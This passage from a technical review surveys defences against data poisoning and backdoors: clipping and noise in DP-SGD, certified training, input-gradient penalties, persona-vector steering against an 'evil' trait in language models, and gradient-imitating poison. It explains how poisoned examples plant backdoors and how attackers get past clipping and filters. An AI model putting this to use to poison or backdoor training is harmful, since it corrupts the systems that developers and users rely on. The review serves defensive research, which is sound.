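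Adding noise can hide the effect of a few poisoned examples. Over T steps, the noise typically moves the parameters by η × σ × C × √T / B in any one direction, which is 0.07 with σ = 1 and batches of 100. One poisoned example directly moves them by at most 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Fifty pushing the same way can move them by 0.5, well above the noise. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help hide the poison, because it shrinks the noise and the poison's effect by the same factor.

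Clipping can also slow the learning of the backdoor relative to the task, which a lower learning rate does not do in the two-parameter classifier. With 1% poison and a trigger of size 3, a poisoned example's gradient starts at a length of about 3.2, while no clean gradient is longer than 1. Clipping at C = 1 therefore leaves the clean gradients unchanged but delays the backdoor's takeover from step 82 to about step 350.

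### Tests of gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They call any method that reduces these differences gradient shaping. They tested DP-SGD as one such method, choosing settings that preserved accuracy even if the privacy guarantee became meaningless.

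In the targeted attacks, the victim retrained an existing model on data that contained correctly labelled poison. For a classifier of customers' purchase records, clipping cut the success rate of a single poisoned example from 47% to 9%, and the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Clipping combined with noise gave about the same protection, and the network lost 15% of its accuracy.

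Attackers could overcome clipping by adding more poisoned examples. On the purchase records, attacks that used several succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit. Lowering the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even though the clean gradients shrink as the model learns.

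Clipping also helped when it was used only before the poison was introduced. When the researchers used DP-SGD only for the original training on clean data, a single poisoned example succeeded 17% of the time during ordinary retraining. When they used it only for the retraining, the rate was 18%. The method therefore protects a model in some way besides limiting the poison's own gradient.

Clipping had mixed results against availability attacks. Adding mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data lowered the accuracy of a two-class clothing classifier by 2.8% without clipping and by 1.1% with it. A stronger attack, which used thousands of copies of a few unusual images, lowered accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with a clipping limit of 2.

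### Later tests of private training

Razmi and colleagues tested backdoors on a pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuning only its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker added a patch to half the images of one class and changed their labels. Adding more noise in DP-SGD generally lowered both clean accuracy and attack success, but the size of each drop depended on the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping limit. The researchers think such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD.

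They then poisoned only a tenth of the class, or about 500 images, and looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept the attack success rate at or below 1%. They also included PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to choose the labels for a final model, and ALIBI and LP-2ST, which add randomness only to the labels.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
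|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.0% | No limit | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 s |

DP-SGD lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points from the undefended model's 91.2%. The privacy guarantee does not explain DP-SGD's success, because with ε = 2 and 500 poisoned images it limits the attacker's influence only to a factor of e^1000. PATE worked best without noise, and therefore without a privacy guarantee.

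Private training is harder to apply to language models. *SafeLM* (2026) notes that private training makes the models' predictions significantly worse when ε is below 3, and that clipping only partly prevents backdoors in federated fine-tuning. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model memorise other people's private data. The attack succeeded against private training at noise levels low enough to keep the model useful.

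### Certified training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate limits on what any attacker of a given strength could achieve. Their method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, which are equal at the start. At each step it does the following:

1. Calculate the range of gradients that each example could have, given every parameter setting within the current limits.
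2. Assume that the attacker has altered a fixed number of examples in the batch, and choose those that would widen the range of the average gradient most.
3. Move the lower limit by the most harmful step in one direction and the upper limit by the most harmful step in the other.

After training, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits. If an input's lowest possible score for one class is above its highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The method works for SGD, Adam and other gradient-based optimisers. It needs gradient clipping only if the attacker can add arbitrary examples, since their gradients would otherwise have no limit.

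An attack may be impossible even when the method cannot certify a prediction, because the limits are often much too wide. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at zero, and each clean example has the gradient θ − 1. The attacker controls one example in each batch of 100, with a gradient clipped to between −1 and 1. After 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the values of θ that the attacker can reach span about 0.02, but the calculated limits are 0.86 apart. The limits widen at every step because the method combines the highest value of θ with the gradient for the lowest value, although no single run could have both.

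Sosnin and colleagues found that the limits widened faster at higher learning rates and in larger models. Larger batches helped when the number of poisoned examples per batch stayed the same. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. Calculating the limits typically less than doubles the training time.

In their medical experiment, they fine-tuned the final part of a small network, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, to separate normal from abnormal eye scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease that was missing from the earlier training. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 10%. When the attacker could make small changes to the images instead of the labels, the limit was about 500.

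These are large shares of poison, but the attacker could not affect most of the network's layers. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, an older method that trains 3,000 separate models and combines their votes gave better guarantees in every comparison. Both results come from models far smaller than a language model. Sosnin and colleagues note that their limits tend to weaken exponentially as networks get deeper.

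### Penalising sensitivity to the input

The penalty that Granziol tested, described earlier, acts on the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters. Training minimises

loss + (κ / 2) × (length of the input gradient)²

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. His theory uses kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and serves as a model of very wide networks. With m nearly identical poisoned examples, the output on a triggered input changes by

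y × s × m / (n × λ + m)

Here y is the attacker's label, s is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, n is the number of training examples and λ is the regularisation strength. If n × λ = 10, 10 poisoned examples produce half the maximum effect and 90 produce nine-tenths of it. In this theory, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows only if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

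Poison can also make the loss curve more sharply around a triggered input, which a defender could look for. The theory gives this extra curvature as

(r² / ℓ⁴) × (change in output)²

where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. If r is small compared with ℓ, the attack can work while leaving almost no curvature to detect. Granziol argues that the penalty acts like a larger ℓ and so makes this condition harder to meet. By his own formula, though, a larger ℓ would make it easier.

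The experiments support the penalty better than this part of the theory does. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack success generally rose with the share of poison and fell as κ increased, and every increase in κ lowered accuracy. Combining the penalty with data augmentation meant that the attacker needed considerably more poison. The earlier finding that longer training revives the attack comes from these CIFAR-10 runs with 2% poison:

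| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Granziol sees signs that longer training improves the trade-off, but the gain is small. The strongest penalty with 450 epochs gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle penalty with 90. The middle penalty with 450 epochs matched the attack success of the weakest penalty with 90, and its accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

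### Steering what a language model learns

A developer who knows which behaviour to prevent can change the direction of the gradient as well as its size. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on answers written to be "evil". Both methods supply the unwanted trait artificially during training and remove it afterwards.

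Preventative steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a persona vector, to the model's internal representation. This vector is the model's average representation of answers with the trait minus its average for answers without it. Inoculation prompting instead modifies each training prompt to include an instruction to show the trait.

A one-number example shows why steering might work. Suppose the training answers fit best when the model's internal level of the trait is 5, and its current level is 1. Ordinary training would raise the level towards 5. If the vector adds 6, the total is 7, so training lowers the model's own level towards −1 to bring the total down to 5. After the developer removes the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start.

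Another language model scored each answer for the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, the researchers also trained the model on answers written in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let it learn.

| Defence | Trait score, strongly evil data | Trait score, milder data | Capital letters learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.3 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | 1.3 | 50.8% |
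| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | 2.0 | 54.8% |

Stronger versions of both methods almost completely prevented the trait but also stopped the model learning to write in capitals. Random vectors and neutral prompts barely helped, so the model did not simply learn to link the trait to any unusual addition. The methods differed more when the model already had the trait. During further training on strongly evil data, steering lowered the trait score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point.

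Grant and colleagues also measured the component of the gradient along the persona vector. It strengthened the trait at the start of ordinary training, weakened it with steering, and was close to zero with inoculation. When they forced this component to weaken the trait throughout one epoch, the score was 0.5 instead of 90. Forcing it to strengthen the trait gave a score of 98 even on normal data, but also made the answers much less coherent. Removing the component left the score at 90, so other parts of the gradient can also teach the model the trait.

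Neither method was better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering reduced it only to 56. The experiments used openly harmful answers with no trigger, so they don't show whether either method would prevent a backdoor. A developer would also need to suspect the right trait before training.

### Poison that imitates malicious gradients

Clipping limits the length of a gradient but not its direction, so an attacker may still do damage with harmful gradients of ordinary length. In distributed training, a malicious participant can send such gradients directly. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) showed that poisoned images can have a similar effect. The paper's attacker sees the model's parameters at every step and supplies new images whose gradients resemble a harmful update.

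With 1% poison in each batch, three of four CIFAR-10 networks trained with SGD failed completely. When a defence averaged only the gradients closest to one another, 5% poison still drastically reduced accuracy, because the poisoned gradients were similar enough to ordinary ones to pass the filter.

Adam was much more resistant. The attack slowed training but did not make the model useless. The researchers attribute this to the way Adam rescales gradients. Without poison, the network reached its best accuracy of 67% after four epochs. With 20% poison, its best was 61% to 63%, after 17 to 34 epochs. Early stopping also limited the damage.

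Bouaziz and colleagues call this attack impractical for now, because someone who posts images online cannot see the model during training or replace the poison at each step. They did not test clipping. Certified training accounts for an attacker who adapts to every batch, so its guarantees would cover this attack if the model is small enough for the limits to remain useful.
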